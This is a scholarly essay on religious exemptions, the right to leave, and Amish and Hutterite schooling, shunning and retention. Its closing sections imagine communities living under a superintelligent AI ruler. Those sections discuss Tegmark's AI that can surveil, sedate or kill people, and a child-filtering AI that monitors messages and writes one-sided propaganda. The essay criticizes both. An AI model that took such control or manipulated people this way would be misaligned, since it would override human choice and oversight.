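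His weakest premise is that respect for fellow citizens requires this kind of reading. People can be sure their neighbors are damned and still defend their right to worship, as many Amish and Baptists do. Lively's civil tolerance requires no more than that. A school could teach it as a rule about how to treat people, along with some plain facts about their beliefs. Frost testified that she could accept lessons about other religions if they did not go into detail. She objected to anything deep enough to compete with her own beliefs, unless the teacher explained why it was wrong, which a public school can't do.

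Macedo also thinks the Amish are easier to excuse because they are few and mostly stay out of politics, whereas fundamentalists are numerous and politically active. That makes sense if the worry is about how elections turn out, but it doesn't address the interests of an individual child, and Macedo admits that the two cases may not differ much from the children's point of view.

The political theorist John Tomasi makes a milder proposal, using the Mozert parents as his main example. He accepts that a liberal culture will always burden some reasonable citizens more than others, but argues that the state should try to even out the burden where it can. According to *Is Liberal Education Illiberal?* (2004), he calls this "tax-flattening." Excusing a few children from one set of reading textbooks would be an easy way to do it.

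### Judgment inside a religious upbringing

Kennedy's witnesses assumed that children learn to think critically by discussing controversial stories in class. The political theorist Shelley Burtt disputes this in *Religious Parents, Secular Schools* (1994), arguing that judges and liberal theorists have misdescribed what religious parents want. A child can practice judgment inside a tradition by interpreting scripture, holding her own conduct to a standard and criticizing the culture around her, for example by asking whether an advertisement is meant to make her covetous. Burtt concludes that public schools should defer to parents' religious objections in all but three kinds of case.

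LaFollette, who thinks the Mozert parents deserved to lose, agrees with part of this. He believes parents have a duty to teach their children definite religious and moral views, even though those views may be wrong, because a child with no beliefs has nothing to compare new ideas with and is likely to be indifferent to them. But he thinks parents may teach firmly only because it helps the child become an adult who can judge for herself, and for the same reason they may not shield her from all other views.

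Burtt's weakest premise is that judgment practiced inside a tradition will extend to the tradition itself. A yeshiva student may argue skillfully about a page of Talmud for years without asking whether the Talmud has authority over him. Frost testified that she did not want her children making critical judgments where the Bible provides the answer. Burtt could fairly respond that secular schools also seldom ask pupils to doubt the schools' own values.

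If LaFollette is right, the case for making children read about rival ways of life is much stronger at fourteen than at six, because young children need something to believe before they can compare it with anything. On this view, the Hawkins County board required such reading partly at ages when it does the least good, and *Yoder* lets Amish children leave school at about fourteen, when they might benefit from it most.

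### Cohen-Almagor's case for intervention

Raphael Cohen-Almagor, a political scientist, has recently argued from the principles of respecting others and not harming them that the state should intervene in Amish schooling so that children do not miss high school. He thinks the Supreme Court gave too much weight to the survival of the Amish community and too little to the children's interest in education. To ease the fear of assimilation, he would offer the Amish high schools and vocational schools of their own.

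This is close to what Justice Heffernan proposed in 1971, and it avoids the main objection to ordinary high school. Cohen-Almagor's weakest premise is that stopping at eighth grade harms a child badly enough to justify force. For girls who read well and are learning a trade, the harm looks moderate. His theory also rests on liberal principles, as he acknowledges in *Just, Reasonable Multiculturalism* (2022), a reply to his critics. An Amish bishop who thinks salvation matters more than personal choice will not accept those principles.

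In another article also titled *Just, Reasonable Multiculturalism?*, Cohen-Almagor writes that studying Amish education alerted him to the problem of child abuse. An isolated child has few outsiders to tell about abuse, and an Amish high school with Amish teachers would not change that by itself. Lessons on what the law forbids adults to do to children, and on how to reach a nurse or the police, would help more, and children need them long before ninth grade.

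### What a state could require

In *Pierce*, the Court protected parents' right to choose private schools but accepted that a state may require "certain studies plainly essential to good citizenship" (quoted in *The Parent as (mere) Educational Trustee*). The law professor Mark Rosen would give strict religious communities wide powers of self-government, but he also wants them to teach children to respect the essentials of a liberal society, a requirement he says the state should interpret "modestly." In *How Much Autonomy Do You Want?*, Maimon Schwarzschild (2014) argues that Rosen underestimates how far such communities would drift from the rest of society and how badly their leaders might treat members. But Schwarzschild is mostly worried about handing over public power, such as control of courts, and a community can run its own schools without that power.

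A minimum that both sides could accept might include:

- reading and writing English well enough to follow a newspaper or a contract, and ordinary arithmetic;
- how laws are made, who may vote, and what rights an adult has against the government and against other people, including her own church;
- the rule that people of other faiths and of none have the same rights, with a short, accurate account of what some of them believe;
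- practice in reading both sides of a public question and explaining what each side is claiming.

Galston can accept this list because nothing in it requires a pupil to examine her own faith. The list covers part of what Arneson and Shapiro think voters need. Gutmann and Macedo would probably find it insufficient, since a child could learn all of it without sitting beside someone from another religion or imagining what it is like to live another way.

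Most of it would not threaten Amish life. Iowa lets officials check that exempt pupils have learned the basics, including how American government works, and Amish schools have kept operating there for decades. The last item would be newer but would fit easily into the three hours a week that Pennsylvania's Amish accepted. At sixteen, a pupil might read two letters about a proposed school tax, one for and one against, and explain in writing what each writer wants and why. She could do that without doubting anything her church teaches about God. For some Hasidic boys' schools, the first item alone would greatly change the school day, but it would leave most of the day for religious study.

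The sides would still disagree about who should set the minimum. *Yoder* left judges to decide how much schooling the Amish could refuse. *Social Reproduction and Religious Reproduction* proposes leaving the decision to legislatures, because only democratic bodies can legitimately decide which shared values schools should teach. It also argues that legislators should impose only the constraints those values require, and should seriously consider exemptions like the one the Amish won. Iowa's legislature did roughly this in 1967, except that it excluded newer denominations. A rule about what children must learn does not need a cutoff date, because a new sect's pupils can take the same test.

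## Whether members can really leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would let communities live by their own rules as long as members are free to leave, and he would see no need for a state test at sixteen. Many defenders of exemptions rely on some version of his view. They reason that if a woman of thirty could leave the Amish and doesn't, she must value the life more than what she gives up for it, so outsiders have little ground for complaint.

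### Islands in a liberal sea

Kukathas set out the full theory in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). Norton (2021) explains the title in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*. A liberal society is the sea and its associations are the islands. The people on each island set its rules and enforce them on one another, and anyone who won't comply leaves or is excluded. The society is liberal because people may form islands and move between them, even if nobody on a particular island cares about freedom.

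Kukathas explained in a 1992 article why he sets such a low standard. Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, quotes him asking why anyone should judge a culture by "meaningful individual choice" if the culture itself does not recognize that value. He asks only whether participants are prepared to acquiesce. He adds that leaving is a real freedom only if a wider society will take people in. The United States meets that condition fairly well, since nobody may force an adult to return to an Amish community and there are jobs nearby.

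He also denies that people are unfree to leave just because they would lose a great deal by leaving. An executive who would lose a fortune by resigning can still resign. That seems right, and a group that people could leave without losing anything would hardly be a community. But defenders of exemptions need more than the freedom to leave. They want to infer that a woman is content because she stays, and that inference is weaker the more she would lose by leaving.

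### Okin and Green

The political theorist Susan Okin thought Kukathas had overlooked differences of power inside a group. He had argued against giving groups special support because a culture's elite and its ordinary members may want different things. Okin replied that this difference is just as good a reason not to leave groups alone. Some women may go along because they have little power, or because they have learned from early childhood to think they deserve less.

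If immigrant parents forced their daughter to marry, Kukathas would have the state annul the marriage if she asked. Okin answered that a family has many ways to stop her from asking. In 1996 an Iraqi immigrant in the Midwest married off his daughters, aged thirteen and fourteen, to two friends in their late twenties. One girl ran away, and the authorities learned of the marriages only because the father asked the police to find her.

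Okin returned to the subject in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), arguing that strict groups often give girls less schooling, marry them early and raise them to put others first, so the people with the most reason to leave may be the least able to. A right to leave also does little for a woman who wants to keep her religion and have an equal place in it.

The Amish fit this description only in part. Amish girls leave school at the same age as boys and choose their own husbands. But the church ordains only men, and Cory Anderson, who studies the Amish population, told Penn State that married Amish women have an average of 7.2 children by age 50. A mother of five who stops believing would have to support her children with an eighth-grade education or risk losing them.

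Leslie Green (1994) argued more generally, in *Internal Minorities and their Rights*, that a right to leave is of little use to someone whom leaving would ruin. A person who gives up her religion, unlike someone who quits a club, may lose her friends and much of her sense of who she is. Green concluded that dissenters keep their rights against their own group even when nobody is stopping them from leaving.

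If Green is right, a right to exit has to include the means of leaving as well as permission. But no state could make leaving painless, so it has to be decided which losses the state should address. In *Culture and Equality*, Brian Barry, a critic of exemptions, divided the losses into three kinds. Some are part of leaving itself; a former Catholic, for example, can't expect to take communion. Others come from people using their own freedom, as when old friends stop calling. Barry thought the state should act on the third kind, losses that a group has no right to impose, such as getting someone fired from a job that has nothing to do with religion.

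### What a person needs in order to leave

Someone who leaves a separatist community needs at least five things:

- some knowledge of how other people live;
- skills that an outside employer will pay for;
- money for the first few months;
- somewhere to go;
- a loss of family that she can bear.

Amish men who leave have fairly good job skills. A nineteen-year-old has usually worked for five years, often for outsiders. Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, studied the settlement around Geauga County, Ohio, where 34 percent of male household heads worked in factories or the lumber industry in 1993 and another 26 percent in construction. A framing carpenter who leaves can keep framing houses. Women have fewer choices without a diploma, mostly cleaning, restaurant work and child care.

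Lack of money is a harder problem for members who want to leave. By custom, many Amish teenagers give their parents most of their wages until they are about twenty-one, so someone who leaves at eighteen may have worked for four years and saved almost nothing. Some former members also say they left without a Social Security number or photo identification, which makes it difficult to rent an apartment or work legally. A state could solve the documentation problem at little cost.

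Many leavers find somewhere to go. Anderson told Penn State that even people who leave tend to stay close to Amish populations. Large settlements have former Amish living nearby who can offer a spare room, and Mennonite churches that allow cars but keep much else that is familiar. A girl in a settlement of fifteen families has far less help nearby.

### When the community owns everything

Members of a Hutterite colony own nothing they could take with them if they left, whereas an Amish carpenter at least owns his tools. *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) concerned the consequences for a member who changes his religion.

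Several members of the Interlake Colony in Manitoba joined the Radio Church of God, an American sect, and the colony expelled them. They asked the courts to divide the colony's property and give them their share. But they had signed articles under which everything belonged to the colony and a member who left or was expelled could claim nothing. The Supreme Court of Canada enforced the articles. Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon, the only dissenter, thought that religious freedom includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that a contract defeats this freedom if it strips a man of everything when he changes his religion.

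Kukathas's principle seems to favor the colony, since nobody stopped the men from leaving. The colony could also argue that common ownership is its religion, and that it had fed and housed these men all their lives. But they had spent their working years building up a farm and left it with no savings. Canadian courts have even upheld taxes on individual Hutterites' shares of a colony's income, though the members never drew the money.

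A full share may be too much to ask. Suppose a colony of 100 people owns land and equipment worth $10 million. If fifteen of them left to follow a new preacher and each took a full share, the colony would have to find $1.5 million, probably by selling land that the other eighty-five live on. Paying each of the fifteen $15,000 instead would cost $225,000. Each payment would cover rent and food while the person looked for work, and the payments would do the colony much less damage. They would also answer Pigeon's objection better than the majority did.

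Canada's courts have since given dissenters some protection, but it is procedural. In a 1992 case, the Supreme Court of Canada considered another Manitoba colony, which held that Daniel Hofer Sr. had removed himself from membership and that three members who supported him had automatically done the same. The colony gave those three no notice of any meeting. It also told three young people who were not yet members to leave, without warning them that they risked expulsion. The court refused to enforce the expulsions because a member is entitled to notice and a chance to answer, but a colony that follows the proper steps can still send someone away with nothing.

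### Rumspringa as a trial of the outside world

People often say that Amish young people have a period to try life outside the community before committing themselves, which the Hutterites lacked. This idea owes much to *Devil's Playground* (2002), a documentary about Amish teenagers in Indiana who drank, took drugs and went to enormous parties, including a preacher's son who was dealing methamphetamine.

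Most rumspringa is tamer, and even the wild kind happens mainly among other Amish. At about sixteen, teenagers join a youth group that meets on Sunday evenings to sing and gives them a chance to find someone to marry. They usually still live with their parents and work during the week. Parents tolerate some misbehavior.

The political scientist Steven Mazie asked in *Consenting Adults?* (2005) whether this makes baptism a meaningful choice. He doubted, with good reason, that it gives young people all that liberal theorists expect of a right to leave. A boy who gets drunk at a party with other Amish teenagers doesn't find out what it is like to study biology, to have close friends outside the church, or to come home to his own apartment after a day at a job he trained for. He may reasonably conclude that the outside world is fun for a while and rather empty, but if those parties are most of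 what he has seen, he knows little about adult life outside the church.

Most other Americans also settle on a religion without having tried another. But a Methodist who has second thoughts at thirty-five can stop going to church and still have Thanksgiving dinner with her parents, so it matters less how much she knew about the alternatives at eighteen.

The timing of marriage adds pressure to join the church. The Amish marry only baptized members, and Anderson puts the typical age at marriage at around 21. A young woman who has found the man she wants to marry may therefore have to take the lifelong vow of baptism within four or five years of her first Sunday singing, even if she is still undecided.

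### How shunning works

The Amish base shunning on Paul's instruction to the Corinthians not to eat with a believer who persists in serious sin, so much of the practice concerns meals. The process begins when a member commits an offense such as buying a car. Usually the deacon and a preacher visit and ask the member to put things right. Many cases end there or with a confession in front of the congregation, and for more serious offenses the church may impose a ban of several weeks. If the member refuses to comply, the bishop proposes expulsion and the congregation votes.

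After that, the rules against sharing meals, rides and business apply, though members may still talk to the person and should help in an emergency. Some families set two tables close together and spread one cloth over both, so that everyone can eat in the same room. Others stop visits altogether. The shunning ends when the person kneels, confesses and comes back. Some districts also lift it for a person who joins another pacifist Anabaptist church. In the strictest groups, it lasts for life unless the person comes back.

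Only baptized members are shunned, because the Amish see shunning as a way of holding people to a promise, and someone who never joined hasn't broken one. Outsiders can respect this reasoning, but the rule treats very similar people very differently. If two sisters leave at twenty-two to train as nurses, the one who put off baptism can still sit down to Christmas dinner with her parents, but the one who was baptized at eighteen can't. Greksa and Korbin note that people who never join also lose some family contact and support, but that excommunication and shunning isolate a person much more, "often completely."

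Shunning only partly fits Barry's second group, people choosing their own company. A neighbor may simply prefer not to visit, but a mother may want to eat with her son and know that the church may discipline her if she does. Choy (2015), in *Religion and the Family*, offers an economist's explanation of why the church doesn't leave the decision to her. Relatives love one another too much to report broken promises reliably, so the community monitors and punishes members instead. Choy supports his model with sociological accounts and data on nearly all the Amish in Holmes County, Ohio. If he is right, shunning works only by overriding a family's affection, so a leaver can't count on a kind family to soften it.

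American law offers little help to former members who are shunned. In 1947 an Ohio jury awarded $5,000 to Andrew Yoder, whose Amish church had shunned him after he left for one that allowed cars. But in *Paul v. Watchtower* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects Jehovah's Witnesses who shun a former member. The later ruling is easier to defend when shunning means refusing meals and visits, since no court should order a woman to have lunch with her son. If a boycott bankrupts a man's harness shop, his loss is closer to those that Barry thought a group has no right to impose.

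### How many leave

The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2025* gives an average retention rate of 85 percent or more, defined as the share of Amish children who join the church as young adults. A man who is baptized at twenty and leaves at thirty still counts as retained.

Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff assembled the broadest evidence. According to Amish America's *Study*, they combined 71 church directories, which list every household in a settlement, into a database of 263,158 people, about 90 percent of the Amish at the time. Anderson says that roughly 85 percent of people born Amish remain, and that fewer seem to have left in recent years. The researchers found only 154 outsiders who had joined over nearly a century, many of whom later left.

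The Geauga study shows how much has changed. Greksa and Korbin used that settlement's 1993 directory to trace 3,768 adult children from 674 families. Combining their figures for men and women gives these results:

| Born | Turned 14 | People traced | No longer Amish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–37 | 1942–51 | 181 | 31 percent |
| 1938–47 | 1952–61 | 467 | 17 percent |
| 1948–57 | 1962–71 | 785 | 11 percent |
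| 1958–67 | 1972–81 | 1,036 | 5 percent |

The exact numbers are uncertain. About 29 percent of the people whom the study counts as non-Amish had no status in the directory, and some of them may have been Amish in another settlement. The youngest group was 25 to 35 years old, so a few more may have left since. The directory also does not separate people who left before baptism from those who left after it. But the fall in the share who left is far too large for these problems to explain, and researchers found a similar fall in the Elkhart-LaGrange settlement in Indiana, from about 18 percent to 5 percent.

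Everyone in the first three groups turned fourteen before the Court decided *Yoder* in 1972, and by then the share leaving had already dropped from 31 to 11 percent, so the ruling can't have caused most of the decline. Amish private schools, which had been spreading for decades, might have caused some of it.

The same study allows a rough check on Okin, because if girls are less able to leave, fewer of them should go. In Geauga, 8.0 percent of women and 8.5 percent of men had left, which is no real difference, but in Elkhart-LaGrange men were about twice as likely to leave as women. Neither result is conclusive. If Amish women have more reasons to leave than men do, equal rates could still mean that more women are staying against their wishes.

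Stricter groups keep more of their children. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* gives figures for Ohio in 2005, when the very conservative Andy Weaver Amish retained 97 percent, the Old Order 86 percent and the more relaxed New Order 60 percent. People who think the Amish are trapped can point out that the strictest groups shun most severely and leave their children least prepared for any other life. But a strict church also drives away half-hearted members, which may make it warmer and more reliable for those who remain. And a New Order teenager who wants a car can join a similar church that allows one, so leaving may be a much smaller step for her.

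### Former members against *Yoder*

There is much less evidence about how leavers fare. The directories record whether a son or daughter is still Amish, but not whether those who left went to college or what they earn. Most of what outsiders know comes from leavers who chose to tell their stories.

Saloma Miller Furlong, who grew up in the Geauga settlement, left at twenty, went back, and then left for good. She graduated from Smith College in her late forties. Ira Wagler first slipped away from home at seventeen, returned more than once, and eventually became a lawyer. Their memoirs are good evidence that an eighth-grade education doesn't permanently shut someone out of a profession, and that catching up can take decades. But someone who gave up and went home after three months is unlikely to publish a book, so the memoirs are poor evidence about the typical leaver.

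Torah Bontrager left the Amish at fifteen and later graduated from Columbia University. She founded the Amish Heritage Foundation, which campaigns to overturn *Yoder*. It argues that the ruling deprives Amish children of an education, and that a child shouldn't have to run away from home to go to high school. In 2018 it held a conference in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, in one of the largest Amish settlements.

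Chief Justice Burger dismissed the needs of people who might later leave as "highly speculative," although Justice White mentioned evidence that many children do leave. Campaigners like Bontrager fairly challenge Burger's view, but they can't show how many others feel as they do. Some former members, including Wagler, write about their upbringing with affection.

An adult who has left would also have trouble bringing the campaign's lawsuit herself, because she is no longer subject to any attendance law. The most likely route is for a state to prosecute Amish parents again, as Wisconsin did, but few officials want to repeat Hazleton. *Mahmoud* has made the Court less likely to abandon *Yoder* anyway. In the meantime, legislatures could help without changing the ruling, for example by paying for adult high school classes and helping people who leave get identity documents.

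### Content, or short of alternatives?

A retention rate of 90 percent could mean that Amish life suits most people who grow up in it, or that many of them would like to leave but can't face the consequences. The long decline in leaving is also consistent with both explanations.

Greksa and Korbin lean toward the view that young people stay because they are content. Between 1973 and 1993, the share of Amish household heads in Geauga who farmed fell from 31 to 17 percent, and more young people worked alongside outsiders just when they were deciding about baptism. Fewer of them left, although more should have if ignorance of the outside world had been keeping them in. Children of factory and construction workers were also no more likely to leave than children of farmers. Greksa and Korbin suggest that young people who see more of the outside world can better compare the two ways of life, and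 mostly prefer their own.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the Amish stay because they have never met anyone else, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they stay because they lack qualifications. Over roughly the same period, a high school diploma went from common to nearly universal, so a boy who left with eight grades of school in 1985 had a harder time than one who left in 1950. Staying also became easier, because a family that lives on wages needs only two to four acres for its horses instead of a whole farm. All three changes would make people less likely to leave, and the directories can't show how much each contributed.

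Patterns within families offer a better clue. At least one younger sibling left in 15 percent of Geauga families whose eldest child stayed Amish, and in 60 percent of those whose eldest left. An older sibling outside can offer a place to stay and explain how to open a bank account, so perhaps many more people would leave if they had that kind of help. Or perhaps some households are unhappy, and several children leave for the same reason. Greksa and Korbin consider both explanations, and they found a few families in which most of the children had left, which fits the second.

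Researchers could test this by comparing families whose eldest child left before baptism with families whose eldest child was shunned. A brother who left before baptism can still come to dinner and talk about his job. If help and information matter, his younger siblings should leave more often than a shunned brother's do. If the cause is an unhappy home, younger siblings in both groups should leave at similar rates.

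The effect of shunning could be measured in a similar way, by comparing neighboring districts that are alike except that one lifts the shunning when a person joins another Anabaptist church. If baptized members leave at about the same rate in both, fear of shunning probably isn't keeping many people in. Researchers would also have to follow a group of Amish children from age fourteen to forty, including those who leave, and record when they were baptized, what they studied and earned, and why any who left came back. The reasons for returning matter because missing the church is very different from being unable to pay the rent.

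Even a careful survey would run into Okin's point that people can learn to be satisfied with little. But everyone's preferences come from somewhere, and a researcher who disbelieves every Amish woman who says she is happy is no longer testing anything. It would be more informative to change people's options and see what they do. A state could offer free evening classes to every adult who stopped school at fourteen, whether or not they stay in the church. Some church districts would forbid their baptized members to enroll, which would itself be worth knowing. In the other districts, if nine in ten members still stayed after several years of classes, it would be hard to maintain that they stay for lack of schooling. If a third left, it would be hard to keep treating today's retention rate as a measure of consent.

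## Communities that refuse a superintelligent ruler

A government with nearly unlimited resources could go far beyond offering Amish adults evening classes and give a house, an income and a cure for any illness to anyone who left the community. People who write about artificial intelligence have imagined such a government, run by an AI far more capable than any human. Some have also asked what should happen to people who don't want to live under it.

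A superintelligent ruler is a superintelligent AI with final authority over a society. A holdout community is a group that refuses its authority or services after most people have accepted them. Nobody lives under such a ruler today, so arguments about holdout communities rest on imagined cases and on comparisons with groups like the Amish.

The Amish are a better model for refusing services than for refusing authority. They turn down high school, insurance and power lines, but they accept that Wisconsin may make laws, and the fathers at New Glarus answered the charges against them in court. An exemption can satisfy a community that wants to be excused from particular rules, but not one that denies a machine's right to make rules at all, because the machine would be granting it.

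### The archipelago and its government

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines that a wizard reveals an unknown chain of islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservative Christians settle one island and lesbian separatists another. Dieters found a community where nobody may leave open boxes of doughnuts at work. Kukathas had described a similar arrangement, but Alexander adds a central authority, UniGov, which stops the islands from attacking one another or damaging one another's climate. It also lets each island decide how much contact it has with the rest, so nobody may broadcast films to a community that doesn't want them.

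Alexander thought UniGov's most important task was protecting children. If a girl raised on the Christian island turns out to be an atheist, she can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free flight out, and UniGov's army will deal with anyone who threatens her or her family. He saw that this wouldn't help a child too young or too frightened to ask, so every child also takes a class from a UniGov teacher, who describes the other islands and explains how to leave.

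These protections go well beyond what Kukathas or Chief Justice Burger required, but they are in tension with each other. An island may shut out every foreign book, yet it has to admit one foreign teacher. If a girl learns to distrust him during the rest of her week, his class may do little, though she would at least know that the embassy existed.

Alexander himself doubted that people would use their freedom to leave. He pointed out that Americans can already move to a state with different laws by driving there and renting a room, yet very few move for political reasons. Property, friends, family and jobs keep them where they are. He didn't think the archipelago was a practical plan, but he wanted societies to move somewhat closer to it.

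An anonymous critic objected in *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex* that the essay never explains who serves in UniGov, what checks its power, or who hires the teachers and writes the curriculum. The islanders pay taxes to a government in which they have no say. Commenters answered that Alexander had offered a simplified model for judging whether a change moves society toward freer association, and that no model fits the real world completely. That is a fair defense of the essay, but a superintelligent ruler would be a real UniGov, and anyone deciding whether to live under one would need answers to the critic's questions.

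The critic predicted, less convincingly, that communities would shrink to one or two members each because anyone facing punishment could start a new island. But Amish people can already join a more relaxed church a few miles away, and most of those born Amish stay.

### Pious sectors under an AI dictator

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagines one scenario in which a benevolent superintelligence runs the world and divides it into sectors. These include "pious" sectors for different religions, where the AI strictly enforces each religion's rules, and a traditional sector where people grow their own food. Some rules, such as a ban on harming others, apply in every sector. The AI gives every child a basic education and teaches them that people are free to move between sectors.

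Someone who breaks a sector's local rules can accept the punishment or leave forever. Tegmark gives the example of two women who fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. They can go to jail, or leave and never see their friends again unless their friends leave too.

This permanent separation is harsher than most Amish shunning, since an expelled Amish woman can still talk to her mother and can return if she confesses. It also seems unnecessary. An AI with hypersonic transport could easily arrange an occasional supper with relatives outside the sector, which would hardly threaten anyone's religion. The permanence also gives people who have broken a rule a strong reason to choose prison.

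Residents of the pious sectors have also refused very little of the AI's rule. Everyone on Earth wears a device through which the AI can watch, sedate or kill them, and the AI's nanotechnology repairs human bodies in every sector. Tegmark doesn't discuss a sect that considers those repairs sinful. Some people in his scenario want more freedom but keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal, so their silence, like Frieda Yoder's answers in court, is poor evidence of consent.

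Another scenario in the same book comes closer to a true holdout. Property rights protect both humans and machines, and some groups of people set up zones where nobody may sell land to a machine. Tegmark compares them to the Amish, who live at least as well as they did in the past, though their neighbors have grown much richer. He thinks the zones might not last. The machines could persuade residents to campaign for land sales, and even committed opponents of the technology might sell some land to save a sick child. But if the machines could cure the child for almost nothing, demanding land from her parents would be exploitative, and the sale would be weak evidence that the parents no longer wanted to live apart.

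### Will people stop refusing?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries that the people least able to make good decisions will refuse AI technology that could help them decide better, and over time will become an underclass. He doesn't think it would be ethical to coerce them. He hopes that a better understanding of science will persuade some of them, and he suspects the problem will fade because most people eventually adopt a new technology when they can choose it individually.

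The Amish are an exception to that pattern because each church district decides together which technologies to accept. Their refusal isn't fading either. If their population kept doubling every twenty years, it would reach about 13.5 million in a century, though growth may well slow. Amodei may still be right about most people who refuse a technology, since few belong to a community that reaffirms its rules twice a year.

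His objection to coercion is most convincing when applied to adults. When parents refuse a treatment for their daughter, she hasn't chosen to go without it, so leaving the family alone isn't respecting a choice she made.

In *Learning from the Amish* (2023), the philosopher Mathias Risse presents the Amish as a community intent on controlling how technology shapes its future. He thinks regulating technology should be almost as central to mainstream politics as it is to the Amish. If he is right, a community could refuse some of what an AI offered because its members had thought harder about the consequences than their neighbors had, and more education wouldn't necessarily change their minds.

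### A village that says no

None of these works examines how the problems that courts have faced with the Amish would arise in a single holdout community. The village described next is invented, and the conclusions about it are argued by analogy. No court or scholar has reached them.

Six hundred people farm a valley in a country that a superintelligent AI governs with most citizens' approval. The AI can cure nearly every disease, gives everyone food and housing, and makes the final decision on every law. The villagers belong to a church that teaches that only God should have so much power over human life. They refuse the AI's medicine and schools, teach their own children through eighth grade, and ask the AI to leave them alone.

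The villagers could probably show, as the Amish did in *Yoder*, that they are sincere and that their religion can't be separated from their way of life. Self-sufficiency would matter much less, because this ruler can feed everybody at almost no cost.

Wisconsin's main reasons for requiring high school, to prepare voters and workers, would also matter much less where the ruler makes the final decisions and nobody needs a job. The village would therefore have a stronger case than the Amish against requirements meant to benefit the public. Its case against requirements meant to protect its children would be no stronger, because the children would still have their own interests, including their health and their chance to choose another life.

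Adults who refuse medicine are the easiest case. American law already lets competent adults refuse most treatment, even when they will die without it, so the villagers might not need a religious exemption. Contagion could harm outsiders, but if the ruler had made 99.9 percent of outsiders immune to measles, each case among them would cause about 0.015 further cases on average. The ruler could also cure anyone who caught it. New York's argument against unvaccinated Amish pupils would be weak here, except as an argument for protecting the village's own children.

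Adults must also be able to change their minds. A man who refused all treatment at thirty may want it at sixty, after finding a lump. The ruler should keep a clinic within his reach and treat him without conditions. His neighbors may refuse to eat with him afterward, but they shouldn't be able to take his house. The ruler should also be limited in how often it may ask him to reconsider. It could inform him with a yearly letter, but it shouldn't try to wear him down with daily appeals in his late wife's voice.

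### The child who will die

Suppose a six-year-old girl in the village has leukemia. The ruler can cure her with one injection, and without it she will die within a year, but her parents refuse.

The village can't show, as the Amish did, that its exemption wouldn't harm a child's health, because this exemption would kill a child. Even the modest version of the open-future argument applies, since death would take away all of the girl's options. She is also too young to use a right to leave. The ruler should treat her over her parents' objections.

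Her parents might say that the injection endangers her soul and that dying at six is a small loss by comparison, and no court could prove them wrong. But the girl hasn't adopted that belief, and a church that baptizes only adults can't easily claim that its rules bind her. If she lives, she can join the church at eighteen and refuse medicine from then on.

The ruler should also interfere as little as possible. A human nurse could give the injection at the girl's home and leave. Curing her leukemia wouldn't entitle the ruler to take her from her parents or enroll her in its schools.

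A ruler that could fix almost anything might start to call almost anything a harm, including poor eyesight, sadness and aging. A useful limit is to ask whether the child could still get the treatment when she was old enough to choose it:

| Condition | If treatment waits until she is 18 | Should her parents' refusal stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Leukemia that will kill her within a year | She is dead | No |
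| A hidden defect, fatal at about 40, that the ruler can repair only before age 10 | It is too late to repair | No |
| Mild shortsightedness that glasses correct | She can have it cured then | Yes |
| Ordinary aging | She can have it slowed or reversed then | Yes |

This rule would let parents raise a child without the ruler's improvements, but not let her die or become permanently disabled for lack of its help. It would need a separate provision for severe pain, because curing a child at eighteen doesn't undo ten years of suffering.

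The parents might accept an older drug from a human doctor. The Amish in Fillmore County, Minnesota, won partly because they offered another way to treat their wastewater, and the ruler should likewise accept a substitute that works nearly as well. If the older drug saves 85 of every 100 children and the injection saves almost all of them, the drug isn't close enough. It might be close enough if the illness rarely does lasting damage.

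A sixteen-year-old who refuses the injection herself is a harder case. Justice Douglas would have wanted to hear from her. If her illness progressed slowly, the ruler could wait until she was eighteen. If she had only months to live, treating her would override a serious religious decision, but without treatment she would die before she could reconsider it. The case for treatment still seems stronger, though less clearly so than for the six-year-old.

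### The fifteen-year-old who wants to leave

Suppose a fifteen-year-old boy tells a visiting nurse that he wants to leave the village and study biology, but his parents want him home. The parents can't rely much on *Yoder*, because Burger left open what a court should do when a child disagrees with his parents.

Alexander's UniGov would fly the boy out the next day. That would be right if someone were beating him or about to force him into a marriage. Otherwise it seems too quick. Fifteen-year-olds sometimes quarrel with their parents and regret what they said, and most countries don't let them move out whenever they like. But making him wait until eighteen would also be a mistake, because he would lose three years of the education he wants.

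A fairer procedure could begin with a private meeting between the boy and a human advocate who works for neither the village nor the ruler. He could then spend two months outside, perhaps with a family that once lived in the village, and attend an ordinary school. If he still wanted to leave, he could stay outside and visit his parents. He should also be free to move back. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a book about alternatives to the nation-state, argues that people should have the means to undo their past choices, and a boy will find it easier to try a new life if he can still see his parents and return to the village.

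The ruler could easily give him most of what people who leave the Amish lack, including money, documents, schooling and somewhere to live, but it couldn't make his mother forgive him. The village may grieve and disapprove, but he was never baptized, so he would have broken no vow for it to punish. His parents shouldn't lose their standing in the church because he used a right that the ruler guarantees.

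A fifteen-year-old girl from a nearby city who wants to live in the village should be able to use the same procedure. If the ruler approved every departure immediately but examined every arrival for years, it would be favoring life outside the village, and the villagers would have good reason to distrust its advocate.

### The filter

With the village's last request, the parents obtain a small AI, separate from the ruler, that controls everything their children read, watch and hear. It is an excellent tutor in algebra and grammar. It also writes exciting stories in which faithful children are always happy and those who leave are always sorry, and it reads every message a child sends. The villagers could defend using this AI without hypocrisy if, like the Amish, they judge a device by what it does to the community.

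The filter might meet the educational test in *Yoder* better than an Amish school would. Pupils could reach eighth grade able to write well and solve equations, and with a few more years of tutoring they might be ready for an engineering degree, so someone who cared only about skills would have little to object to.

People need some knowledge of how others live to be able to leave, and the village would still not provide it. Burger never had to consider isolation this complete, because Amish children meet non-Amish neighbors and customers, and some attend public elementary schools. A child behind the filter might learn about the outside world only from a system built to make that world look frightening.

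Alexander and Tegmark both protect children from this by requiring some outside teaching. *Farewell to Westphalia* similarly argues that nobody can give up the right to know about other communities, because the right to leave is worth little without it. The book still lets a community "spin the merits of the external world". On that view, the village's parents may teach that city people are damned, but they may not hide that some city people are content and would welcome a newcomer.

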